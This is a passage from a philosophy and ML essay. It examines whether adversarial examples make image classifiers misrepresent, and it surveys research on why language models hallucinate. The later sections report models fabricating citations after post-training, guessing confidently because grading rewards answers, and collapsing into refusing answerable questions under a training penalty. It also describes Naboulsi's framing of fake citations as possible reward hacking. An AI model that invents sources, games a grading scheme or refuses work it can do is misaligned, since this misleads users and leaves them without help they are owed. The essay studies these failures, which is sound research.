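Suppose the furry texture in the dog-and-cat classifier is too faint for people to see, and an attacker adds it to a photograph of a cat. The texture unit fires, as it did for 475 of the 500 dogs in training, and the network gives a probability of 0.95 that the picture shows a dog. We can describe the network as making a mistake about a cat, or as correctly detecting a pattern that is in the picture. Experiments on adversarial examples are relevant to both descriptions, but we can't use them to decide which is right without some view of what the network's states represent.

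### The case for correct detection

In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier summarizes Neander's theory as the claim that a state represents F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. Training strengthened the texture unit's connection to the output while the unit was responding to the texture, and the texture makes it fire now. So the unit seems accurate, like the frog that snaps at a pellet that really is small, dark and moving.

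The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues support the comparison. Their second network learned only from altered pictures and still did well on ordinary ones, so at least some of the patterns that attackers add must also occur in ordinary pictures and predict their labels.

It is also unclear why the altered picture should count as the mistake and not the original. Definitions of adversarial examples usually start with a picture that the network labels correctly and look for a close neighbour with a different label. But the distance is the same in both directions, and *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) asks whether the original should then count as "adversarial" from the neighbour's perspective. Nothing in the distances or the network's calculation settles this, so people decide by looking at the pictures.

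Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that attackers solve the same mathematical problem as people who want to explain a network's decisions. Both look for an input x′ that makes

d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where f(x) is the network's verdict on x and d measures distance. For a bank's network, the answer might be that an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Nobody takes this to show that the network is wrong about people who earn £45,000. Browne and Swift don't think the difference from adversarial examples lies in how thinly the change is spread, since changing a single pixel is often enough to change an image's label. They think it lies in meaning. We understand what an income is and why it might matter for a loan, but a pixel means very little to us.

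When a small change to the input flips the network's verdict, whether the new verdict is a mistake depends partly on whether the thing the input describes has changed too. Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 writes £45,000 on the form. The network receives the same numbers as it would from someone who really earns £45,000, and its verdict fits the form but not the applicant.

The altered cat is like the false form, which weakens the comparison with the frog. The pellet really is small, dark and moving, but the dog's furry texture is only in the picture, not on the cat. On Neander's theory, a visual state represents an object and not the light it reflects, which is only a means of responding to the object. By the same reasoning, the texture unit represents a texture on an animal, so it misrepresents the altered cat. Its response counts as a correct detection only if the unit represents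 a pattern in the picture instead.

One reason to call an adversarial example a correct detection is that a classifier's input data are its only source of information about the world, as Facchin observes in *Troubles with mathematical contents*. Some useful patterns in the data may also come from cameras or backgrounds and correspond to nothing on the animal. But Neander does not conclude that frogs represent light, even though light is all their eyes receive. For faint changes to an image file, correct detection is therefore harder to defend than it looks, even on the theory that suits it best.

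### The case for misrepresentation

The texture unit influences the output because textured dogs far outnumbered textured cats in training. If an attacker had added the texture to every cat in the training set, the total contribution to the gradient for the unit's weight would have started at −0.5 × 475 + 0.5 × 500 = +12.5, and the weight would have fallen slightly below zero instead of growing. The attack breaks the correlation between the texture and dogs, which explains why training kept the unit. On Millikan's theory, this correlation also gives the state its content, so the altered cat makes the state false, as the pellet does for the frog. Papineau would agree, since he holds that the truth condition is whatever makes the consumer's behaviour appropriate, and the label "dog" is appropriate only for a dog.

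On Millikan's view, a state can represent one property and be caused by another, so a network could represent dogs even though it only receives pixel values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she answers a similar complaint about animals by asking how a tortoise could otherwise think that there is food in some direction, since nutritiousness is invisible and can't cause a visual state. The two properties need only have gone together often enough for the consumer to benefit, and 475 times in 500 is surely enough.

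The disjunction problem also returns if we let the output represent whatever triggers it, because the network could then never be wrong about anything, including the 25 textured cats in its training set. A defender of correct detection can avoid this by naming a pattern that we can identify independently of the network. But then the network will presumably miss that pattern sometimes, or respond when it is absent.

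Neander has objected that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. A frog gains nothing from a fly that is infected or has a crow standing next to it, so perhaps the frog's state represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Likewise, the network's output might represent a dog in an unaltered picture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries information about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function of producing states that match such a condition. Similarly, the training pictures gave the network no way to distinguish altered pictures from unaltered ones, so the absence of tampering is a background condition and the content is just "dog". An attack can therefore produce an output that is true by luck, for example if someone adds the faint texture to a photograph of a hairless dog and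 the network labels it "dog".

A classification that many networks share can still be a mistake, since teleosemantics can accommodate most cases of reliable misrepresentation, as Artiga argues.

Pietroski might object that the network has no idea of a dog at all, because it will label any number of textured cats "dog", much as his kimu would walk up to a red flag among the snorf. But people labelled the training pictures to record which animal each one showed, whereas nobody gave the kimu a task.

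### An accurate unit and a false output

One compromise is that the intermediate unit correctly represents the pattern while the output misrepresents the animal. Suppose a child dips a thermometer in hot tea to fake a fever. The thermometer correctly shows the tea's temperature, but the parent wrongly concludes that the child has a fever. This compromise fits the view that the classifier's output represents dogs while a unit with many uses represents something like a texture.

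*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2019) examined single neurons in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. The real images that strongly activated a neuron tended to share something recognizable, such as an object or a part of one. The adversarial images that activated it did not match what the neuron seemed to mean. For example, a neuron that seemed to mean "bird's head" would fire at pictures with no bird's head in them. Either the neuron misrepresents these pictures, or it never meant "bird's head".

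*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) divides a ResNet-18 classifier into an encoder, which turns the picture into an internal state, and a final step that turns this state into a label. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero under an attack that limited how much each pixel value could change. The study attributes most of the wrong labels to the encoder, which looks like evidence that the internal state was inaccurate. By contrast, *Ignition Phase* (2025) attributes adversarial vulnerability mainly to reliance on non-robust features rather than to encoding errors.

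These claims conflict less than they seem to. The case study judged the internal state by whether it had the features people would expect for a class like "truck". If we judged the same state by whether it matched a non-robust pattern in the picture, it might well be accurate. So the compromise depends on assuming, without showing, that the intermediate state has a content on which it is accurate. Someone who assumes a different content will find an error in the same place.

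It also leaves open where in the network the error begins. The toy classifier has one unit and one output, but a real network has many layers. The first layer responds to the altered pixels exactly as they are, and the last gives a false label. Somewhere in between, the content has to change from a pattern in a picture to a kind of animal, and there may be no single layer where this happens.

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) is more sceptical. It argues that even if each layer represents the layer before it, this doesn't establish that any of them represents the dog. Adversarial examples add to the problem by casting doubt on the assumption that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. A teleosemanticist can accept both points. On their theory, a layer represents dogs because of the function it got from training, not because it represents another layer that represents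 dogs. And a fragile mechanism can still have a function, as the bacterium's magnets do even though a bar magnet can misdirect them.

### Could the network represent only numbers?

Frances Egan has proposed that a cognitive system really represents the inputs and outputs of the mathematical function it computes. On her view, saying that it represents edges or dogs is a convenient gloss on how computing this function helps in a particular environment. A classifier would then represent lists of pixel values and probabilities, and it would misrepresent nothing when given the altered cat, because it computes its function correctly.

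Facchin uses adversarial examples against this view. Contents are supposed to explain patterns of success and failure, so mathematical contents should vary systematically with the failures. If your hand overshoots a cup because your motor system calculated too large a movement, a larger miscalculation should lead to a larger overshoot. But networks with different weights, designs and even training sets often give the same wrong label to the same altered picture, even though the numbers inside them differ. Facchin adds that researchers knew what function these networks compute but were still surprised by adversarial examples, and that the explanations they have since proposed refer, at least indirectly, to things in the world and to which of them people find similar.

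The surprise is weak evidence, since we can know a function's formula without knowing its value for every input. The claim about different numbers is also weaker than it was. In the small networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, attacks transferred between two networks much more often when both arranged their overlapping features in a similar way. This similarity is mathematical, and networks with different weights can share it.

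A simpler point seems to me more damaging to Egan's view. On her account, a system makes a mistake when it miscomputes its function, and the network does not miscompute anything when it labels the altered image of a cat "dog". We can call the label a mistake only by referring to cats and dogs.

Treating the contents as mathematical doesn't make them determinate either. Facchin describes a device that takes two symbols and outputs @ if both are @, and # otherwise. The device computes "and" if @ stands for "true", but "or" if @ stands for "false". Connecting it to more devices doesn't help, because we can always swap "true" and "false" throughout.

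### Patterns that the processing creates

Many people in the debate about adversarial examples assume that the patterns networks respond to are either real features of the data or noise. Buckner argues that some may be *artefacts*, which are systematic, reproducible patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Artefacts can carry useful information, but they mislead people who don't know where they come from.

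The Doppler effect is one of his examples. Suppose a train with a 400-hertz horn passes you at 34 metres per second, a tenth of the speed of sound. You hear about 444 hertz as it approaches and 364 hertz as it leaves. A naive listener might think the horn itself has changed pitch. Someone who understands the effect can use the shift to calculate the train's speed, and weather forecasters use Doppler shifts in much the same way.

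Buckner's other main example comes from the mathematics of waves. We can approximate a signal that jumps suddenly from −1 to 1 by adding up smooth waves:

S(x) = (4/π)[sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …].

Just after the jump, the sum overshoots and reaches about 1.18 instead of 1. Adding more waves moves this peak closer to the jump, from x = π/10 with 5 waves to x = π/250 with 125, but never removes it and hardly changes its height. This is called the *Gibbs phenomenon*. The overshoot helps locate the jump, but it gives the wrong value for the signal there. Buckner imagines using such sums to analyse a heartbeat. The overshoot might help a doctor distinguish the phases of the heart's rhythm, but could cause serious mistakes if someone used it to set a pacemaker's voltage.

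Artefacts do occur in neural networks. Some early image generators left a faint checkerboard in their pictures, which researchers traced to a setting in the network's design and could then predict and reduce. Buckner does not claim that all non-robust features are artefacts. Networks may also detect real patterns that we can't see, just as an animal with four kinds of colour receptor can see contrasts in some birds' plumage that are invisible to most people.

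Suppose an early layer of a classifier produces an artefact, a ripple next to every sharp edge in a picture. A later unit responds to the ripple, and training keeps the unit because edges help to identify dogs. On Millikan's theory, the unit represents an edge, because the later layers depended on an edge being there. It also seems to represent an edge on Neander's theory, because it responds to edges by responding to the ripple, which is a step in the network's own processing. If an attacker produces the ripple without an edge, the unit misrepresents on both theories. So if adversarial examples exploit artefacts of this kind, the case for correct detection loses the support it seemed to get from Neander's theory.

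The content changes if other layers use the same activity to measure brightness. Their measurement would then be too high next to every edge, even in ordinary photographs. On a consumer-based theory, one state could be accurate about where an edge is but inaccurate about how bright the picture is there. If training never used the ripple, the ripple has no function and, on a historical theory, no content, but it can still wrongly activate a unit that does have a function.

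Buckner suggests testing whether a pattern is an artefact by analysing the same data with methods that differ in their settings and seeing whether the pattern persists. The evidence so far is mixed. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks of different designs, which counts against their being artefacts of one design. But Li and colleagues found that they transferred poorly between networks with different training objectives, as we would expect if they were artefacts of one kind of training.

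### Contents that people lack

People may be unable to grasp S, the property that StopSignDetector learned to respond to. Suppose an attacker adds S to a picture that contains no stop sign. Whether the network is then wrong depends on what makes it a stop-sign detector rather than an S-detector. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, accept that the makers of an image classifier want its outputs to have familiar meanings, such as "duck" or "goose", but stress that it is hard to say what would give them these meanings. An output in English isn't enough, because our words could have different contents when the system produces them.

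They give an example of such an alien content. People in some community are dying younger, and nobody knows why. A data-mining system goes through medical records, weather reports, traffic data and other sources, and picks out a factor that doesn't fit any of our categories like "disease" or "violence". We could look for the closest thing our language can express, or we could adopt a new word, "gloobish", for whatever property the system picks out, and learn to use it.

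If the label "dog" had an alien content, applying it to the altered cat might be a correct detection that only looks like a mistake to people. Buckner makes a related point in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) using Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both words. W. V. Quine suggested that people prefer "green" because evolution shaped our sense of similarity. A network has no such ancestry, so it may well generalize from its training pictures in ways that seem as strange to us as "grue". This difference could explain why people see a mistake where the network has applied its own category consistently, but it doesn't show that the network's category is worse for prediction.

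For an ordinary classifier, though, the output has a familiar content because of what the labels are for. Alien contents are more plausible for units in the middle of the network, or for a system like Cappelen and Dever's data-miner, which has no labels to match. A network with alien contents can still make errors. The adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues studied fool one network but not four others that differ only in their starting weights. If the five networks share an alien category, the one whose output differs has probably misapplied it.

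### Four kinds of adversarial example

Whether an adversarial example is a misrepresentation or a correct detection depends partly on how it was made. The table is based on the assumptions that the output represents the kind of thing in the picture and that the unit represents a pattern that was useful in training.

| Input | Output | Unit in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Faint change that adds a useful pattern | False | Accurate about the picture, false about the animal |
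| Faint change that adds no useful pattern | False | False, if it has a function |
| Stickers on a real stop sign | False | Accurate about both the picture and the sign, if the stickers bear the pattern |
| Nonsense image | False, or neither true nor false | Depends on whether the pattern is there |

The response to a faint change with no useful pattern comes closest to malfunction. The unit fires in the absence of the thing it had the function of responding to, because of a quirk in this network's weights. But malfunction in the strict sense requires a defect, and it is debatable whether the quirk is one. The network has never worked better, and the quirk may not have affected its response to any picture in its training. In that respect the network is more like the bacterium beside the bar magnet than the frog with a damaged brain.

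In one experiment that Buckner describes, stickers on a real stop sign led a classifier to label it a yield sign. This case matches Neander's frog much better than a faint change to an image file does. The camera recorded the sign faithfully, and the pattern the classifier responded to was on the sign itself. A unit that represents the pattern is therefore accurate, whether we take it to be about the picture or about the object. The output is still false, because the object is a stop sign. Similarly, a bird that avoids a harmless hoverfly because it has the yellow and black stripes of a wasp has detected the stripes correctly but is wrong about the danger.

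It isn't clear what a correct answer to a nonsense image would be. The toy classifier has to divide its probability between "dog" and "cat", so it can't reject a picture of static. If its output means "this is a dog", the output is false. But if it means "given that this is a dog or a cat, it is probably a dog", the condition isn't met and the output is arguably neither true nor false. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks learn what things look like, which allows a third reading. If the output "school bus" means only that the picture looks like a school bus, it may be true of a pattern of yellow and black stripes. If every training image that looked like a school bus showed one, training would not have distinguished this reading from the usual one.

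### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training gives a network a different history, and so perhaps different functions. Its developers look for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner step searches for the permitted change δ to a training picture x that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture with its correct label y, and the two steps alternate throughout training.

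Suppose the attacker can add the faint texture to any of the toy classifier's pictures or erase it. If the texture unit's weight w is slightly above zero, the texture counts towards "dog", so the attacker erases it from every dog and adds it to every cat. The 500 cats then contribute about +0.5 each to the gradient, or +250 in total, and w falls. If w is slightly below zero, the attacker does the reverse. The 500 dogs then contribute about −0.5 each, or −250 in total, and w rises. So w stays close to zero, and the texture unit no longer has a role in labelling. A real network would have to rely on other features, and usually becomes somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

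The loss of ordinary accuracy after adversarial training doesn't prove that the training gives the network a new task instead of correcting an error. One might think it does give a new task if the unit was already correctly detecting a useful pattern. The loss seems to support this view, since one wouldn't expect correcting an error to make a network worse at its original task. But a bank clerk who stops trusting signatures will accept fewer forgeries and turn away more honest customers, and the forgeries that the clerk used to accept were still mistakes.

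Suppose that a network with ordinary training and one with adversarial training both label the same altered picture of a cat "dog". Both outputs are false, but the ordinary network is in a situation that played no part in its history, like the bacterium beside the bar magnet. The other network was trained on altered pictures throughout, and the errors that remained didn't stop its method from being the best one that training found, so its mistake is more like a vervet's false alarm. Drawing this distinction seems to be a strength of historical theories. We expect more of a network whose developers trained it to resist attacks, and it is natural to say that it has failed at something the ordinary network was never selected to do.

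On Millikan's approach, the limit ε that the developers chose for training doesn't by itself determine the kind of error. The kind of error depends on whether the circumstances that explain the network's past successes still hold. If the developers allowed changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, a change of 9/255 is outside the training. But if the network resisted the smaller changes by relying on large shapes, and the larger change leaves those shapes intact, conditions may still be Normal at 9/255.

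Identical networks with different training histories are an awkward case for historical theories. Suppose a network with ordinary training happens to withstand most small attacks. Its developers give a copy adversarial training, but every gradient is zero, so no weight changes. The two networks then make the same mistake on the same altered picture. On a historical theory, the copy has made a kind of error that its training allowed, while the original has encountered a kind of input that played no part in its training.

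Teleosemanticists already accept that physically identical creatures can differ in what their states represent, as do many philosophers who reject teleosemantics. The two networks differ less than that, since both outputs mean "dog" and both are false. They are like two identical watches, one of which the maker tested and sold for diving. If both leak at a depth of 40 metres, only the diving watch has failed to do what it was for, but a repairer would find the same fault in both and fix it the same way.

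This does count against using a historical theory to diagnose networks. An engineer who wants to predict or prevent the next mistake needs to know the weights and the likely inputs, and once these are known, the training history adds nothing. But engineers usually don't know enough about what the weights do, so the history is useful evidence about which changes the network can withstand. The objection counts much less against the theory as an account of content, because such an account is meant to explain why a state is there and what it is for, not to predict what it will do next.

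## Why do language models hallucinate?

Someone has to alter an input to make an adversarial example, but a language model can give a false answer to an ordinary question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

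### False claims, unfaithful summaries and invented sources

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on what we check it against. The wrong birthdays conflict with the facts, but a statement can also conflict with a document the user supplied. If a newspaper reports that a fire injured 12 people and a model's summary gives 20, the summary misreports the document even if a later count shows that 20 is correct. Conversely, a model that faithfully summarizes a false report makes a false claim about the world.

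Kalai and colleagues follow earlier authors in calling a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the user's prompt and *extrinsic* if it contradicts the training data or external reality. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The word appears in the prompt and has one D, but DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials.

Models also invent sources, such as court cases or journal articles. A reference with a wrong detail is harder to classify. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, counts it as an ordinary error if it still points to the intended work, and as a fabrication if the wrong detail makes it point to a different one. Access to real documents reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. Naboulsi cites reported rates of 17 to 33 per cent for commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases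 before they answer.

Some false answers change each time someone repeats the question, as the birthdays did. Researchers often call these *confabulations*, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes them as arbitrary answers that a model gives without enough knowledge. Other false answers are stable because the training text repeats them. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) gives the example of the myth that humans use 10 per cent of their brain, which appears more often than the truth in large collections of text. Better training text should reduce errors based on myths, but not errors about facts that nobody wrote down, such as an unrecorded birthday.

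### Why true training text can still lead to false output

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical account of errors in *base models*, which are language models that have been pre-trained but not yet post-trained. They show that a base model will tend to produce errors even if its training text contains none. This needs proof because some models never err, such as one that always says "I don't know" or one that only recites its error-free training documents. But neither of these models matches the probabilities of language in general, which is the aim of pre-training.

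Let V be the set of valid texts, E the set of plausible but erroneous ones, and p the training distribution. The model assigns each text x a probability p̂(x), so its error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to E. Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier that answers the question "Is this text valid?" The test set is half valid texts drawn from p and half errors drawn at random from E. The classifier accepts a text if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of the test set that it gets wrong, then

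err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability of the accepted texts under the model and under p.

In the proof, 2 · err_iiv is the share of valid texts that the classifier rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts, because half of the test set is valid. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| in the model, so the model produces accepted errors at least as often as their share of E. If the classifier rejects a share r of valid texts, the model gives the accepted texts a total probability of at most 1 − r + δ, and the rejected texts at least r − δ. No rejected text has a probability above 1/|E|, so the rejected valid texts have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rejected errors have at least r − δ − |V|/|E|.

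If the training text never gives a person's birthday and a model must name a date, it has no information to go on and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the classifier's threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below that threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test set. Since δ is zero and |V|/|E| is 1/364, the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 per cent. The actual rate is almost the same, at 364/365.

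The bound is weak if δ is large, but pre-training tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted texts too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down a little would lower the loss, and if it gave them too little, scaling their probabilities up would. A small δ is a weak form of *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain. OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

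So the theorem does not show that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes the inevitability of hallucinations as a common misconception, because models can abstain.

A model may also fail the classification task because its design is unsuited to the problem. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes it harder to count letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. An older kind of model predicts each word from only the previous two, so after "out of" it cannot use a pronoun from earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind".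 If the two endings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

### Facts that appear once

Many facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* showed that calibrated models must hallucinate about these "arbitrary" facts. The 2025 paper extends the result to models that receive questions and can say "I don't know".

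Suppose the training text gives 1,000 birthdays, counting repetitions, and 200 belong to people whose birthday appears only once. The *singleton rate* is then 0.2. If we remove one of the 1,000 entries at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the remaining text never gives that person's birthday. This suggests that a new question drawn in the same way has roughly a 20 per cent chance of being about a missing birthday. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who used it to estimate the probability of outcomes not yet seen in a sample. The model may well get the singletons themselves right, but their number indicates how many other facts are missing.

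For questions whose answers are random and independent of one another, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, m is 364. If sr is 0.2 and δ is zero, the bound is about 18 per cent with 100 million examples but only about 8 per cent with a million. The theorem tells us less about facts that are partly predictable, and models seldom err on facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday.

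*Innovation* (2026) argues that more training text would not drive the hallucination rate to zero, because a model that goes beyond what it has observed must hallucinate at a rate proportional to how often it does so. According to the paper, the bound by Kalai and Vempala can become vacuous as the training text grows, so that bound alone may not rule out a rate of zero.

Producing a narrower range of text does not always reduce hallucination either. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) defines an algorithm's "breadth" as roughly the share of a target language that it eventually produces. For any hallucination rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, the paper constructs a collection of languages for which some algorithm achieves both, but no algorithm can hallucinate less, even with no breadth, or achieve more breadth, however much it hallucinates.

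*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) considers limits that come from the theory of computation. Allowing a model to abstain turns these limits into a trade-off between avoiding errors and answering more questions. These theorems concern idealized languages and worst cases, so we cannot infer from them how often any particular chatbot is wrong.

### How grading rewards guesses

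Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers want high scores on tests that give no credit for abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave none and one gave partial credit.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 20 per cent chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, so the model should abstain.

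If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 3 points (the preprint gives 2, but its formula yields 3). Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to include such penalties and state the threshold in the instructions. They think adding a few separate hallucination tests would not be enough, because a model that always guesses would still do better on all the others.

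The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much hallucination the grading causes. A test score affects a network's weights only if developers choose training methods or rewards that raise the score. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) treats the claim that rewards favour answering as one of five hypotheses about mechanisms. To test it, researchers would randomly assign different rewards in training and measure hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions.

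*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues more confidently that reinforcement learning, in which training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, selects against declining to answer if only correct final answers earn a reward. As evidence, it cites a study in which training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made a model more prone to hallucinate about tools, although the training did not involve tools. The paper attributes three failures, including this one, to the missing reward for declining to answer, and says this account would be refuted if a single change that did not involve declining to answer cured all three.

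### When the penalty becomes a training reward

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can go wrong when developers also use the penalty as a reward.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a refusal scores 0. A model has a 90 per cent chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20 per cent chance on the rest. It gains 0.6 points on average by answering a question of the first kind and loses 2.2 by answering one of the second. The best policy is to answer only the first kind, which averages 0.3 points over all the questions. But a model that answers everything averages −0.8, so answering less often on both kinds also improves its score. If training reduces answering equally on both kinds, the model may end up refusing everything and averaging 0, and the developers would see the reward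 rise throughout.

Once the model rarely answers, the change is hard to reverse through training. If a is the model's probability of answering, training adjusts the quantity that controls a in proportion to a(1 − a). This factor is about 0.106 when the model answers 88 per cent of questions and 0.0099 when it answers 1 per cent. Developers usually add a term to the reward to keep the model close to its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that the effect of this term contains the same factor, so it is also weak when the model rarely answers.

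In their experiments, it took at most ten steps of training for a model with 1.5 billion weights to stop answering questions that it could still solve. A model with 7 billion weights later began to answer again, but they ran that test only once. They recommend training the model instead to answer every question and report its confidence c. It earns a reward for correctness plus a score of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers can then withhold low-confidence answers when people use the model. In the experiments this raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered.

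The results show that a rule that gives a perfectly rational test-taker the right incentive can have a very different effect on a network that learns by gradients. They do not count against Kalai and colleagues' proposal to use penalties in tests, and the proofs do not cover ordinary language models in full generality.

### Does post-training teach models to invent sources?

Naboulsi's study is relevant to the incentive account because it compares the same models before and after post-training. It used 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had none, so any source a model gave for the last group was invented.

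Across twelve versions of open-weight models, fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent after post-training. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models. The difference between these two changes was 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect.

These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi also trained a program to choose between answers by surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It chose the post-trained output 86 per cent of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

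But even after three more models joined the sample, the data did not support one of Naboulsi's preregistered predictions, that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest. A simpler explanation for the rise in fabrication is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A model that supplies references on request has many more chances to invent one than a base model that may just continue the text. The study did not change the reward during training, so it cannot show that the reward is the cause. The models had between 8 and 72 billion weights, well below the scale of leading commercial systems. Only one person labelled the answers used to check the automated judge, and the judge sometimes failed to confirm real works when its web searches got worse, which would make some of the fabrication rates too high.

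### Is the trouble that models lack propositions?

*Language Without Propositions* argues that most of the usual explanations of hallucination are incomplete. Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the most probable token, does not stop hallucinations, so random choice can't be their main source. Proofs that every model must fail on some specially constructed questions don't explain why models get simple ones wrong. According to the paper, the underlying problem is that models represent tokens rather than propositions, and only propositions can be true or false. A model therefore blends things that tend to occur together and cannot check whether they belong together.

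This may explain some errors about facts that the training text does contain, but it isn't needed to explain the birthday errors. A system with a perfect internal list of true propositions would still almost certainly get Kalai's birthday wrong if the list didn't include it and the system had to name a date. Whether truth is any part of a model's function is a separate question. Studies of models' internals also make it harder to claim that a model's internal states are the same whether its answer is true or false.

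### Familiar names

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers internally. They replaced parts of the network with a substitute whose components were easier to interpret, traced which components activated or inhibited others, and tested the results by changing activity in the original network.

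Researchers found a group of features that is active by default and leads the model to decline to answer. A familiar name activates other features, which inhibit this group, and the model answers. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. When they ask about "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers made up, the default group stays active and the model declines. But when the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

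A hallucination can occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal to answer but the model lacks the requested fact. For example, the name of the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy was familiar to the model, but when the researchers asked it to name one of his papers, it gave a famous paper that he did not write. Something similar may have happened when Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong answer, but nobody traced the steps inside those models.

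The mechanism fits well with the statistical account. Recognizing a person's name is a different task from recalling a fact about them, and the name may appear in hundreds of documents while their birthday appears in one or none. However, the evidence is limited because the tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

According to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), Ferrando and colleagues found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to knowledge of an entity. Mechanisms they identified in base models also affected the behaviour of the chat models built from those base models. So models seem to learn to recognize familiar names during pre-training, and to connect this ability to refusal during post-training.

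### Neurons that predict a false answer

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons whose activity predicts a hallucination. They sampled several answers to each of many trivia questions, marked them as right or wrong, and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the answer itself. Using these measurements, they trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, with a method that sets most neurons' weights to zero. The remaining neurons that predicted a wrong answer are the "H-neurons", which made up less than 0.1 per cent of the neurons in each of six models.

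In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the classifier judged 81.0 per cent of trivia answers correctly, compared with 61.1 per cent for a classifier that used the same number of random neurons. Its accuracy was 86.6 per cent on questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine. In Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on such questions was only 43.1 per cent, lower than that of the random-neuron classifier.

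Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons are linked to a general tendency to comply, and that guessing is one form of it. The neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, so they probably emerge during pre-training.

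Cavus and colleagues repeated parts of this work on two models with 4 billion weights each, using only questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. Prediction again succeeded, but it worked better on some sets of questions than on others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, prediction for Gemma 3 4B scored 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.811 on trivia and 0.628 on questions from web searches.

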